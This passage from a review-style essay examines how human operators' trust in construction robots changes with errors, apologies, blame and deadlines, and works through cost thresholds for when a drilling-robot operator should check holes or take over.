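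Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to errors by an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each of 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. The errors were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others. Participants then bid part of a fixed sum of money for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The bidding procedure gave them no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

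People who had seen more errors bid less, as the trust model would predict. The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool's success rate in the demonstration was a fair guide to its later performance, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The value therefore fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6, so in Lee and See's terms the bids had rather low resolution. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their ability to do that could explain some of their caution.

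Participants' bids depended little on which diagrams the tool had got wrong. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger effect, partly because earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate after it fails at something easy. Participants did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, but they did not clearly bid less.

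Keeping only a total of errors could mislead a drilling operator, because the total omits where each one occurred. At the site described earlier, the robot misplaces 1% of holes in plain concrete and 10% near dense steel. If a tilted camera adds three percentage points to both rates, bad holes become four times as common in plain concrete but only 1.3 times as common near dense steel. One bad hole in plain concrete is therefore much better evidence of a tilted camera than one near dense steel.

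People may still be able to make such distinctions. The experiment varied where the errors occurred and compared average bids, but it didn't measure whether people learned to use the tool for one kind of diagram and avoid it for another. Participants also saw only ten examples, and an operator who works with the same robot for months has a much better chance of learning where it goes wrong.

### What survives, and at what error rates

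The model's most basic prediction, that people lose trust in a machine and become less willing to use it when they see it fail more often, is well supported. Its prediction that trust will rise again as the machine improves has less support, because a bad start prevented this in one experiment, though trust did recover in another that began better. The idea that people will watch an unreliable machine more closely has the weakest support of the three. In the 1992 and 2019 experiments, reliability made little difference to monitoring, but having other work to do made people worse at it.

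Some of these results may fit the model if people didn't see enough of the machine's errors. That explanation works for the Dalhousie participants, who had no feedback, and for people who overlooked faults on a gauge. It works less well for Yang and colleagues' participants, who let the final outcome affect their trust even though they knew when the aid was wrong.

All this evidence comes from machines that fail much more often than most working robots. In Yang and colleagues' most reliable condition, the aid made about four errors in 40 trials, which participants completed in about ten minutes. An operator who checks ten holes a shift would need an average of ten shifts to find four bad holes at site B and 40 shifts at site A. August Robotics claims 99.97% accuracy for its floor-drilling robot, which at that rate would drill more than 13,000 holes for every four errors.

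At such low error rates, predictions of trust depend heavily on the method of extrapolation. Suppose an operator sees the result of every hole. If each good hole adds 1.2 points of trust and each bad one removes 3.7, as in some of Yang and colleagues' trials, trust rises whenever fewer than about a quarter of the holes are bad, so it would reach the top of the scale at both sites. But if the operator counts successes and failures and gives each failure 2.5 times the weight, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, trust settles at about 0.98 at site A and 0.91 at site B. The operator would then distinguish the sites but somewhat underestimate the robot at both.

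Rare errors could also affect people in ways that neither calculation includes. Each error is more surprising, which might make trust fall further, but the long gaps between errors give the operator more time to stop checking. Furuya and colleagues' participants probably saw more than a hundred failures in about an hour. At site B, an operator making ten checks a shift would take 250 shifts, or roughly a year, to find that many.

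## What studies of construction tasks have found

Very few experiments have tested how trust changes with performance in work that resembles construction. For a 2024 review, Chang and Hasanzadeh narrowed 3,802 search results on trust in robots and automation to 115 papers. Only seven concerned trust between workers and robots in construction, and one of those was itself a literature review. Most of the seven looked at how a single factor affected trust and treated trust as static, and five measured it with questionnaires. All six experiments used virtual reality, although one then had workers operate a real machine.

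Since then, researchers have used real robots more often. In *Human Responses to Failure and Task Pace in Construction Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Park, Baek and colleagues had 11 people supervise a robot arm drawing lines, and varied its pace and failures. Two larger experiments from 2025, with 30 participants each, measured trust repeatedly during the work.

Other recent work is about opinions of robots. Man, Zhang and colleagues, in *Construction Collaborative Robots Acceptance Amongst Construction Workers*, examine how initial trust and perceived risk affect whether workers accept collaborative robots. The practitioners interviewed for *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots* also named cost and uncertainty about change as barriers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modeling Trust in human–Robot Collaborative Construction*, model the risks to trust using factors drawn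 from the literature and experts. This work may help predict whether a crew will accept a robot, but it can't show whether the crew's trust would change with the robot's error rate.

### Apologies after a failure

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, by Hossein Naderi and colleagues at Virginia Tech, is the closest thing to a test of the trust model on construction-style work. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam blocks for a wall the student was building, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. The researchers scripted a success and then a failure in each task. The robot showed a glad face after the success, and after the failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust after each event, and their average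 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were as follows.

| Moment | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Students' trust in the robot fell by about 20 points after the failure in each task. They then regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. The apology may not have caused all of the recovery, because every student received one and some of the trust might have returned without it as the surprise wore off.

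The robot did no work between the failure and the rating that followed the apology, so the students had no new evidence of what it could do. Even so, their ratings of its competence rose from the low 50s to the low 60s in the fetching task, and their ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s. The 14-item questionnaire covers whether the robot is friendly and pleasant as well as whether it is reliable, so a higher score can partly mean that people like the robot more.

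Whether the restored trust is better calibrated depends on where trust stood before the apology. Suppose the drilling operator expects 2 bad holes a shift, then 6 after a bad morning, then 4 after an apology. The apology halves the operator's error at site A, where the true average is 2, but doubles it at site B, where the true average is 8. An apology can therefore correct an overreaction or undo a justified loss of trust. It can't improve resolution, because the operator hears the same words at both sites.

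An apology would be more useful if the robot gave one only when it had detected a mistake, since the operator would then learn which mistakes it can detect. But the robot would not apologise for a misplaced hole that it had classified as good, and the operator most needs to hear about those holes.

Some students seem to have wanted evidence rather than an apology. Among the five with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology in the fetching task, though five people are too few to support a general claim. Several of the pessimistic students said that on a noisy site with a deadline, an apology is worth less than immediate action. A corrected delivery would at least have given them some evidence about the robot.

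Naderi and colleagues also asked whether students would give the robot another chance at a similar task. 90% said they would after one failure, and 63% after two. By then the robot had failed at half its jobs, and a drilling robot with that record would be returned to its manufacturer. Students may be more forgiving because nothing in the laboratory depends on the wall.

### Who gets the blame

Students in that experiment could easily see that the robot was at fault, but the cause of a failure is less obvious when a person and a robot work together. *Attributing Responsibility for Performance Failure on Worker-Robot Trust in Construction Collaborative Tasks* (Chang, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 35 engineering students, nearly half of whom had worked in construction for more than a year, laid blocks on a virtual building site. Each student spread the mortar and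 positioned a cobot called MULE, which lifted the heavy blocks. Drones flew overhead, and an on-screen assistant warned the student when one approached.

Everything worked for the first seven minutes. In the next seven, MULE failed to release blocks properly, one drone hit the student, another hit a co-worker, and the assistant gave wrong information. MULE would also fail to place a block if the student positioned it badly or forgot the mortar, so a student could easily mistake the malfunction for their own error.

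All 35 students noticed MULE's malfunction, but their average trust in it fell only from 4.61 to 4.47 on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Trust fell by an average of 0.31 points among the 16 who blamed MULE and did not change among the 19 who blamed themselves. The difference between the groups was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.046) and would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test, so the study needs repeating with more people.

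If the effect is real, it is a problem for the trust model, because the students saw the failure but more than half blamed themselves. If the drilling operator blamed their own parking for errors caused by a tilted camera, checking more holes wouldn't help until they learned the cause. Chang and Hasanzadeh describe a related result, in which people trusted a fully autonomous bricklaying robot less than one that needed their help. Working alongside a robot may make people more willing to trust it and to excuse its failures.

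### When one robot's failure affects trust in another

The students' trust in MULE also seemed to depend on their trust in the other machines. Among the 19 students who lost trust in both the drones and the assistant, trust in MULE fell by an average of 0.33 points, while among the other 16 it rose by 0.08. The pattern was similar among students who blamed themselves for MULE's failure. Trust in MULE fell by 0.25 points among the eight who had lost trust in the other machines and rose by 0.18 among the other 11.

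Chang and colleagues call this trust transfer. They suggest that the students put the machines in one category because all were automated. But the students' own questionnaire answers determined which group each student was in. A student who was annoyed by the second session, or who gives low marks after any bad experience, would have marked everything down without transferring trust between machines. Every student also saw MULE fail in the same session. A stronger test would make only the drones fail, for a randomly chosen half of the students, and then compare the two halves' trust in MULE.

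Transferring trust from one robot to another is sometimes reasonable. If a delivery robot and a drilling robot use the same navigation software, one robot's wrong turn is some evidence about where the other will drill, but it is almost no evidence if they share only a building site. In Lee and See's terms, an operator who can't tell these cases apart has poor functional specificity, and their trust in the drilling robot could fall sharply on a day when it drilled every hole correctly. A crew that has spent a year with a reliable programmed robot might also trust a learned robot before seeing whether it is reliable, and this opposite error may do more harm.

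The kind of failure may matter too. *Impacts of Physical and Informational Failures on Worker–Autonomy Trust in Future Construction* (2025) also used a simulated bricklaying task. It reports that people trusted the machines significantly less when they identified either a physical failure or an informational one, in which a machine gives wrong information. For a drilling robot, that might be a log that lists a shallow hole as full depth. An operator who believes the log has no reason to trust the robot less. In the study, people who perceived a high risk also trusted the machines less.

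### Deadlines and heat

Building work usually has a deadline, which can reduce how much attention workers pay to a robot. Chang, Borowiak and Hasanzadeh, in *The Importance of Situational Awareness in Future Construction Work*, used the same virtual site with 36 students and added a third seven-minute session, in which students could earn extra money by laying 25 blocks in the time allowed. They tracked how long students looked at the drones to measure situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening nearby, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

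Purdue University's *Human-Robot Teaming* describes a drone strike meant to alarm the students taking part, who could hear the blades as the drone approached before it flew into their virtual bodies. Their average trust in the drones fell from 4.17 to 3.16 on a five-point scale, then rose to 3.96 after the session with the bonus. Yet they looked at the drones for an average of only 2.9 seconds in that session, compared with 8.2 seconds in the first, and the number of separate looks fell from 27 to 12.

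The researchers conclude that time pressure helped trust to recover, sometimes to the point of overtrust. The fall in attention fits that account, but the students may have regained trust simply because the drones had stopped hitting people, as the first-order equation predicts. The paper describes drone strikes only in the second session. Without a group that did the third session at an ordinary pace, nobody can tell how much the bonus contributed to either change.

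Sogand Hasanzadeh, who worked on these experiments, asks in the Purdue article how long workers will take to regain trust after a malfunction. In this case they regained about 80% of the lost trust in seven minutes. If trust was returning to its original level, that implies a time constant of about four and a half minutes, compared with the five shifts assumed for the drilling operator. The difference probably reflects the length of the sessions more than how people would respond on a site.

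The drop in attention matters more for calibration. In the last session, students who had lost trust in the drones looked at them for about as long as those who hadn't (2.9 and 2.8 seconds), so distrust did not clearly make people more watchful once they were in a hurry. If a deadline reduced an operator's measuring by the same proportion as the students' attention, ten checks a shift would become three or four. The ideal statistician would need about 30 shifts on average to recognise site B's error rate, up from ten. Measuring a hole is very different from glancing at a drone, but it takes longer and is probably easier to skip.

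Physical conditions can also affect trust. *Trust as a mediator between physical climate conditions and human–robot collaboration efficiency* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which workers and a robot tied reinforcing bars in summer. They did some of the work under an aerial building machine, a large platform that makes part of the site more like a factory, and the rest in ordinary, harsher conditions. Under the platform, efficiency was about 19.8% higher and the workers trusted the robot more. Trust statistically accounted for part of the link between conditions and efficiency.

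A comfortable site may also help the robot and the worker perform better, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. If comfort alone raised trust, an operator could trust the drilling robot more at a cool site than at a hot one, regardless of its error rate at each. This would be especially misleading if the cool site were site B.

### Training on a demolition robot

Adami, Rodrigues and colleagues ran one of the few trials with construction workers, reported in *Impact of VR-Based Training on Human–Robot Interaction for Remote Operating Construction Robots* (2022). They recruited 50 people from building projects on a university campus, more than half with at least five years in the industry, and randomly assigned them to two kinds of training. The machine was a Brokk 110, a demolition robot that a person controls with buttons and joysticks.

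One group of workers trained in virtual reality, using the robot's real controller to move a simulated robot. The other group took a traditional course with an expert trainer and a real robot. Each type of training lasted about two hours. One worker in the virtual-reality group found the equipment uncomfortable and dropped out. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 2.81 to 4.19 in the virtual-reality group and from 2.88 to 3.40 in the traditional group.

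These results don't show that virtual reality itself made the difference. About six workers shared the robot in each traditional session, so each got less practice than a worker who had a simulator to themselves. The virtual-reality group also had to complete an assessment after each module. Adami and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two whole training packages and cannot separate the causes.

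The results also don't establish that the higher trust was warranted. Both groups rated the same model of robot, but no score on the questionnaire corresponds to the robot's actual reliability, so the appropriate rating could be 4.2, 3.4 or neither. Workers in the virtual-reality group also gave their second rating before they had operated the real robot, so their trust rested on a simulation. The simulation used the manufacturer's specifications and had been checked by an expert from the company, which is a reasonable basis for trusting a machine that follows joystick commands. It would be a much weaker basis for trusting a learned robot, whose errors may come from dust and shadows that a simulator leaves out.

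Some evidence supports the higher trust. When the workers later drove the real robot, the virtual-reality group scored 0.98 out of 1 for situational awareness and the other group scored 0.86. Better operators may get better results from the same machine, so they may be right to expect more of it. But the questions covered things like where the power cable lay and whether the arm would hit anything, and an operator could answer them all correctly without knowing how often the robot fails.

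*Participants matter*, a follow-up by Adami, Singh and colleagues (2023), compared workers with graduate students who took the same virtual-reality training. On a knowledge test marked out of 100, the workers' average rose from 10 to 70 and the students' from 17 to 87. Trust rose more among the workers, by 1.38 points against 1.06. The two groups finished with similar trust in the robot, although the workers knew considerably less about it. The test covered safe operation rather than reliability, so this isn't direct evidence of overtrust, but it shows that a rise in trust is a poor measure of what people have learned.

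Before training, students trusted the robot more than workers did (3.30 against 2.81). Most of the other experiments here used students. If workers generally start with less trust, experiments on students could give wrong estimates of both how far a worker's trust has to rise and how far a failure would lower it.

A better test of training would use two versions of the simulator, one in which the robot rarely fails and one in which it often does. If the training is good, operators who use the second version should trust the robot less than those who use the first. If both groups trusted it equally, the training would be building trust regardless of the robot's reliability.

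### Measuring trust from the body

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so several groups have tried to estimate trust from physiological signals instead. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, had 30 people take turns with a real robot arm stacking ten blocks. They recorded heart activity, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and muscle activity, and asked about trust after each block. Their model sorted trust into three levels with 81.1% accuracy. The body signals alone gave 78.5%, and a score based only on how far the stack leaned gave 73.1%. Much of what the sensors showed about trust could therefore also be inferred from the blocks.

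In this experiment, people's trust in the robot and their mental workload were both highest in the hardest condition, in which they saw the blocks only through upside-down video. They may have valued the robot more because they were doing badly themselves, which would fit the earlier evidence that reliance depends partly on self-confidence. But since trust and workload rose together, the sensors may have been detecting effort at least as much as trust.

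*Analyzing Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Collaboration through Psychophysiological Responses* (2024) found that skin conductance was the signal most sensitive to differences in the robot and the workspace during a virtual bricklaying task. On a summer site, heat would also affect skin conductance by making operators sweat. Physical responses also vary from person to person, and Chang, Gonzalez Garcia and colleagues look at fitting prediction models partly to the individual in *Partial Personalization for Worker-robot Trust Prediction in the Future Construction Environment* (2024).

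Sensors can follow changes from moment to moment, which would help measure temporal specificity. They can't show whether trust is well calibrated, because that also requires knowing the robot's error rate. Guo and colleagues trained their model to reproduce questionnaire answers, so if an operator at site B sincerely reported a level of trust that was too high, a perfect model would predict that same level.

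### An experiment on unannounced drift

None of these experiments followed experienced operators for weeks on a working site with a robot that rarely fails. None changed a robot's error rate without notice and then tracked trust until it settled. The failures were usually staged and obvious, and came within minutes of each other.

An experiment on the drilling robot could fill most of this gap. In it, 64 experienced operators would each supervise a robot for 30 shifts as it drills into concrete ceilings built for the experiment, because nobody should deliberately drill bad holes in a real building. The software would place 1% of the holes out of tolerance. After ten shifts, it would raise that rate to 4% for half the operators without telling them. Half of each group would learn the result of every hole, while the others would learn only the results of their own ten checks per shift.

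At the end of each shift, the operators would estimate how many of the next 200 holes will be bad. Unlike a rating on a five-point scale, this estimate can be compared directly with the robot's error rate. The operators would also fill in a trust questionnaire, because expecting bad holes isn't quite the same as distrusting the robot. The researchers would record which holes each operator checked and when they took over, and calculate what the ideal statistician would have concluded from the same checks.

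If only the fully informed operators adjusted to the change, the result would be consistent with the trust model, and the others would have failed to adjust because they lacked evidence. If even the fully informed operators kept expecting two bad holes a shift, that would be strong evidence against the model. If operators adjusted their expectations but kept checking the same number of holes, that would suggest that trust matters less for reliance than the model assumes.

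With 16 operators in each of the four groups, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three bad holes between two groups' average expectations. This assumes that individual answers have a standard deviation of three, which is a guess. The robots would have to drill 384,000 holes, 24 times as many as in the Frankfurt project, which may be one reason nobody has run the experiment.

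A cheaper study could follow a dozen operators through already planned moves between real sites, with a surveyor measuring every hole and reporting the bad ones to a repair crew. The researchers couldn't choose when the error rate changed or by how much, and on some moves it might not change at all. But the operators would face real deadlines and complaints from the pipe fitters, which a study using a purpose-built ceiling would leave out.

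## When an operator should rely on the robot, check it or take over

Trust matters on a building site mainly because it affects whether operators leave the robot's holes unchecked, measure them or drill by hand. The best choice depends on both how often the robot fails and what each option costs, so two equally large errors in trust can have very different consequences.

### The break-even error rate

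Suppose that measuring a hole takes c minutes and always reveals whether it is good, and that a bad hole nobody notices causes K minutes of extra work later. If the robot's error rate is p, leaving a hole unchecked costs pK minutes on average, and checking it costs c. Checking therefore pays when

p > c/K

If a check takes 1 minute and an unnoticed bad hole causes 60 minutes of rework, the threshold is 1/60, or about 1.7%. For a shift of 200 holes, the time spent on checks and rework is as follows.

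| Error rate | Expected rework if nobody checks | Time to check every hole | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (site A) | 120 minutes | 200 minutes | Leave unchecked |
| 4% (site B) | 480 minutes | 200 minutes | Check |
| 8% | 960 minutes | 200 minutes | Check |

An operator who arrives at site B still expecting a 1% error rate, and so checks nothing, wastes 280 minutes of the project's time per shift. If the robot's error rate then rose to 8%, an operator who still expected 4% would be off by more percentage points, but the mistake would waste no time because the operator would already be checking every hole.

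Miscalibrated trust does harm here only when the true error rate and the rate the operator expects are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the harm is small if the true rate is close to the threshold. For example, if the true rate is 1.8%, an operator loses 216 minutes by leaving every hole unchecked, only 16 more than by checking them all.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied the same rule to factory parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker that tested every incoming circuit for 30 cents. A faulty circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were faulty, but only 0.015% were. The tests wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 for each 60-circuit television.

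If the error rate is known and constant, and every hole is equally likely to be bad, the best policy under this rule is to check either every hole or none, so checking ten holes in 200 is never best. The ten checks a shift in the earlier calculations make sense only because they provide information, or because the operator has no time for more.

K should include only the work that checking promptly would save. If redrilling a bad hole takes ten minutes even when the operator finds it at once, finding it early saves 50 minutes instead of 60, and the threshold rises to 2%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes the same subtraction in a model of people checking work drafted by AI.

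Few contractors could say exactly how much time is lost to an unnoticed bad hole (K), but a rough estimate may be enough. If a check takes one minute, it is right to leave the holes at site A unchecked as long as K is less than 100 minutes, and to check those at site B as long as K is more than 25 minutes.

### Checks that miss errors

An operator can't find every fault in a hole with a tape measure. If a check finds only a share s of the bad holes, it is worth doing when p exceeds c/(sK). A check that finds 80% of them raises the threshold from 1.7% to 2.1%, which doesn't change the decision at either site. A check that finds 40% raises the threshold to 4.2%, so spending a minute per hole on it would not be worthwhile even at site B.

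Operators who check holes can also reject good ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) holds the rate of false alarms fixed in its model of error detection, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error. If the operator at site A wrongly rejected 1% of the good holes, about half of the holes they rejected would be good.

A longer check usually finds more errors. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. Suppose it takes one minute on average to find a fault in a hole, and missing it loses 60 minutes. The best time to spend on each hole is then about 53 seconds when the error rate is 4% and 94 seconds when it is 8%. The difference between these error rates therefore matters when the operator can choose how long to check.

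In Lijo's model, operators generally lose more time by trusting a machine too much than by trusting it too little by the same factor. An operator who expects a 4% error rate when the actual rate is 8% would lose about 61 minutes a shift by looking too briefly, while one who expects 8% when the actual rate is 4% would lose about 39 minutes by looking too long.

In the model, an operator who always spends the best amount of time checking each hole misses bad holes amounting to 1.7% of all holes, whether the robot's error rate is 4% or 8%. A better robot saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of bad holes left in the ceiling until the error rate falls below the threshold.

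A more reliable robot can leave more bad holes in a ceiling if the operator stops checking its work. If a one-minute check catches every bad hole, an operator whose robot fails 2% of the time should measure every hole and would leave no bad ones. If an update cuts the failure rate to 1.5%, the operator should stop measuring, and three bad holes a shift would get through. The total time lost falls from 200 minutes to 180, but the pipe fitters would reasonably say that the work had got worse.

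Lijo tested how beliefs about error rates affect checking by having one AI model review briefs drafted by another. The reviewer could check the figures against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. The reviewer was an AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so this is weak evidence about construction workers. But the experiment isolates the effect of a false belief about the error rate, which is hard to do with people.

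### Errors that could injure someone

Average losses are a reasonable guide when a mistake means an hour of redrilling, but a poor one when it could injure somebody. Suppose each unchecked hole carries a one-in-a-million chance that a pipe falls and kills a person, and a planner values that loss at a million minutes of work. The expected loss is one minute per hole, the same as the time a check takes. The decision then depends entirely on a value the planner chose and a probability nobody can measure, since ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million faultless holes. The person who saves time by skipping the check is also unlikely to be the one at risk from a falling pipe.

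Fixed rules work better for these risks. Builders already test every eyebolt that holds a safety harness, however good the installer's record. A drilling crew could keep people out from under the drill and scan for live cables before every hole, no matter how much they trust the robot.

### When the operator should take over

Whether an operator should take over also depends on how quickly and accurately they work. Suppose drilling a hole by hand takes three minutes more of the operator's time than leaving it to the robot, and the operator misplaces 2% of holes. If nobody checks those holes, each one adds 3 + 0.02 × 60 = 4.2 minutes on average. An unchecked hole drilled by the robot adds an average of 0.6 minutes at site A and 2.4 at site B.

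Even at site B, where the robot makes twice as many errors as the operator, drilling by hand would take the most labour, because it would use three minutes to avoid 1.2 minutes of rework. Taking over would save labour compared with leaving the robot unchecked only if the robot's error rate exceeded 7%. If the operator can check the robot's holes and redrill a bad one in ten minutes, taking over makes sense only when the robot fails about a third of the time.

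Many models of reliance compare trust with self-confidence instead. In the simplest ones, operators work by hand when they trust themselves more than the machine. An operator at site B who knew both error rates would then take over, which would be a mistake because the comparison leaves out how long drilling takes. Time may also be one reason why participants in an experiment mentioned earlier relied on a system they trusted less than themselves. Williams and colleagues cite another study suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation, which the simple comparison doesn't predict either.

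Operators may also be slow to switch between automatic and manual control. In Gao and Lee's model, as Williams and colleagues describe it, the difference between an operator's trust and self-confidence gradually builds a preference for one mode, and the operator switches only when that preference passes a threshold. An operator who went back to hand drilling after a morning of robot errors might therefore keep drilling by hand even after their trust had begun to recover.

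Operators also need to calibrate their confidence in their own work. If an operator thinks they misplace 2% of holes but the true figure is 6%, each hand-drilled hole takes an average of 6.6 minutes, counting time lost to errors, instead of the 4.2 they expect. If the robot failed 9% of the time and they had no way to check it, they would take over and lose more time than if they had relied on it, even if they knew its error rate exactly. Crews that measure only the robot's holes would not discover this misjudgment.

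Whether the operator checks the robot's work also depends on who has to fix its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker and the employer may gain and lose different amounts. If the drilling operator spends only 15 minutes dealing with each bad hole, because the pipe fitters do the rest of the rework, the operator's own threshold is 6.7%. Leaving the holes unchecked at site B then suits the operator. Better-calibrated trust would not help, because the operator may already know that 4% of the holes there are bad. The contractor would have to give the operator time for checking or count rework time against the drilling schedule.

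Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in operators' ability to check can lead to sharply different behaviour. At site B, an operator whose one-minute check finds 45% of the bad holes should check every hole, since the threshold is 3.7%, while one whose check finds 40% should check none. A deadline can have a similar effect by making each minute more valuable, which may partly explain why students in the virtual bricklaying experiment watched the drones less when they could earn a bonus.

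### Why some checking should continue at site A

By the threshold, nobody should check holes at site A as long as the error rate stays at 1%. But checking a few gives the operator a chance to notice if the rate changes. Ten checks take ten minutes and save an average of 10 × 0.01 × 60 = 6 minutes of rework, so they add only 4 minutes to a shift.

Now suppose somebody knocks the camera during a long job at site A, and the error rate rises to 4%. Each shift of unchecked drilling then loses 280 minutes compared with checking every hole. If the operator makes no checks, the first warning may come from the pipe fitters 15 shifts later, after a loss of 4,200 minutes. If ten pass-or-fail checks a shift reveal the problem after 12 shifts, they save three shifts' losses, or 840 minutes. Ignoring false alarms, the checks save more time than they take if such a rise happens more than once every 210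 shifts.

The case for ten checks a shift is much stronger if the operator records each hole's error in millimetres, because the operator might then detect a tilted camera within two shifts, saving 3,640 minutes. The checks would then be worthwhile even if the camera moved only once in 900 shifts.

The same warning applies to Deming's rule. SPC for Excel explains that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning its results vary only by chance around a steady rate. Papadakis, who analysed manufacturing examples of the rule in 1985, calls continuous monitoring a critical assumption. In several of those examples, the process never became good enough for the manufacturer to stop inspecting everything. A learned robot whose error rate drifts is out of statistical control, so its operator can't use last month's 1% error rate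 as a reason to stop measuring its work.

Operators who keep checking the robot's work may also keep their ability to check it. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the chance of missing an error depends on the combined evidence from human skill and an automated checker, which sometimes breaks down. If the drilling robot measured its own holes and the camera it used failed, the crew would need somebody who could still measure them by hand. A person who hadn't measured a hole for a year would probably be slower and less accurate.

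### Scoring decisions instead of trust

Some researchers argue that calibration is the wrong target because the consequences of people's decisions can matter more than their exact level of trust. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) score people's use of advice by the resulting gains and losses. They compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, then divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

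They applied this to an experiment in which people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

The same can happen at a drilling site. In the earlier example, a third of the holes at site B were near dense steel, where 10% were bad, compared with 1% in plain concrete. With a threshold of 1.7%, the crew should check only the 67 or so holes near steel.

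| What the crew checks at site B | Checking plus expected rework |
|---|---|
| The 67 holes near dense steel | 147 minutes |
| Those 67 and 33 others | 160 minutes |
| Every hole | 200 minutes |
| 67 holes chosen at random | 387 minutes |

Checking the right number of holes in the wrong places adds 240 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for checking 33 holes too many. A crew following this approach would spend more time marking the steel on the ceiling plan and less time asking whether it trusts the robot.

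One reply is that calibration can use the same scores. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) measures how much calibrated trust improves performance rather than what people feel. It also says calibration is necessary for the most appropriate decision. Taken literally, that is too strong, because an operator who expects 4% bad holes when the truth is 8% still makes the right choice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines whether people's judgements and reliance both follow what a system can do in the conditions they meet. By that definition, checking the wrong holes is a failure of calibration, one that Lee and See's functional specificity already describes.

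Trust is still worth measuring separately because it helps explain why operators skip checks. Those who skip them out of trust need better evidence, while those who lack time need a different schedule. Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance when fully understanding the automation is impractical. Few operators will compute a threshold for each hole, so they will often act on their general attitude to the robot.

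That attitude is difficult to compare with performance. *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of a system meant to calibrate trust during use, compared a score for the person's trust with a score for the system's trustworthiness. The two scores came from different kinds of evidence, and every session began with a verdict of too little trust, before the person and the system had communicated. The study suggests comparing the underlying evidence instead. For a drilling crew, that could mean asking operators how many bad holes they expect and comparing their answers with the number measured.

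In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to both approaches when a decision is ill-defined. They give the example of a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about the shortest path, then slips in a storm because the path has no shelter. The advice was trustworthy, but the shortest path was the wrong goal. They accept that calibration is useful when goals and options are clear. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works only in such cases because it assumes people know the value of each outcome.

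Most of this objection doesn't apply to the drilling example, because it is clear what counts as a hole within 10 mm of its planned position. The objection applies better when the ceiling doesn't match the plans. A robot can then drill every hole exactly where the drawing shows it and still leave the pipes running into a duct. The crew should stop and check whether the drawing is right, which they can't learn by measuring the robot's accuracy.

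### Changing how people and robots work together

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw study trust in terms of interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other to do a job. In their work on design, they ask whether each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. On this view, a crew should look at each step of the work before considering its overall level of trust. It might list who parks the robot, who confirms its position and who can step in if either step goes wrong.

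For example, the robot could project a dot onto the ceiling before it drills, and the operator could compare the dot with the plan and move it if necessary. If that takes ten seconds a hole and catches half the errors, the expected time lost at site A falls from 120 minutes a shift to 93. The quick look therefore saves time there, although a full measurement did not. At site B, relying on the quick look alone would lose 273 minutes a shift, so measuring every hole would still be better. Faster checks can therefore improve the work without any change in the operator's trust.

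Supporters of calibration can reply that this is partly their own idea. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) describes calibration as continuous updating through interaction. It credits the trust researcher Bonnie Muir with recommending that, as part of calibration, designers help users decide which functions to give the machine. The operator must also judge how often the dot is misleading. If the same camera places the dot and aims the drill, both could be wrong in the same direction.

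A more direct challenge comes from John Lee of Lee and See, who helped develop the calibration model. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that the goal is to support "a process of trusting" through the automation's responsivity, rather than to maximise or calibrate trust. They contend that a focus on calibration neglects cooperation and resilience. As people become a machine's partners instead of its supervisors, they argue, its ability to respond and to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

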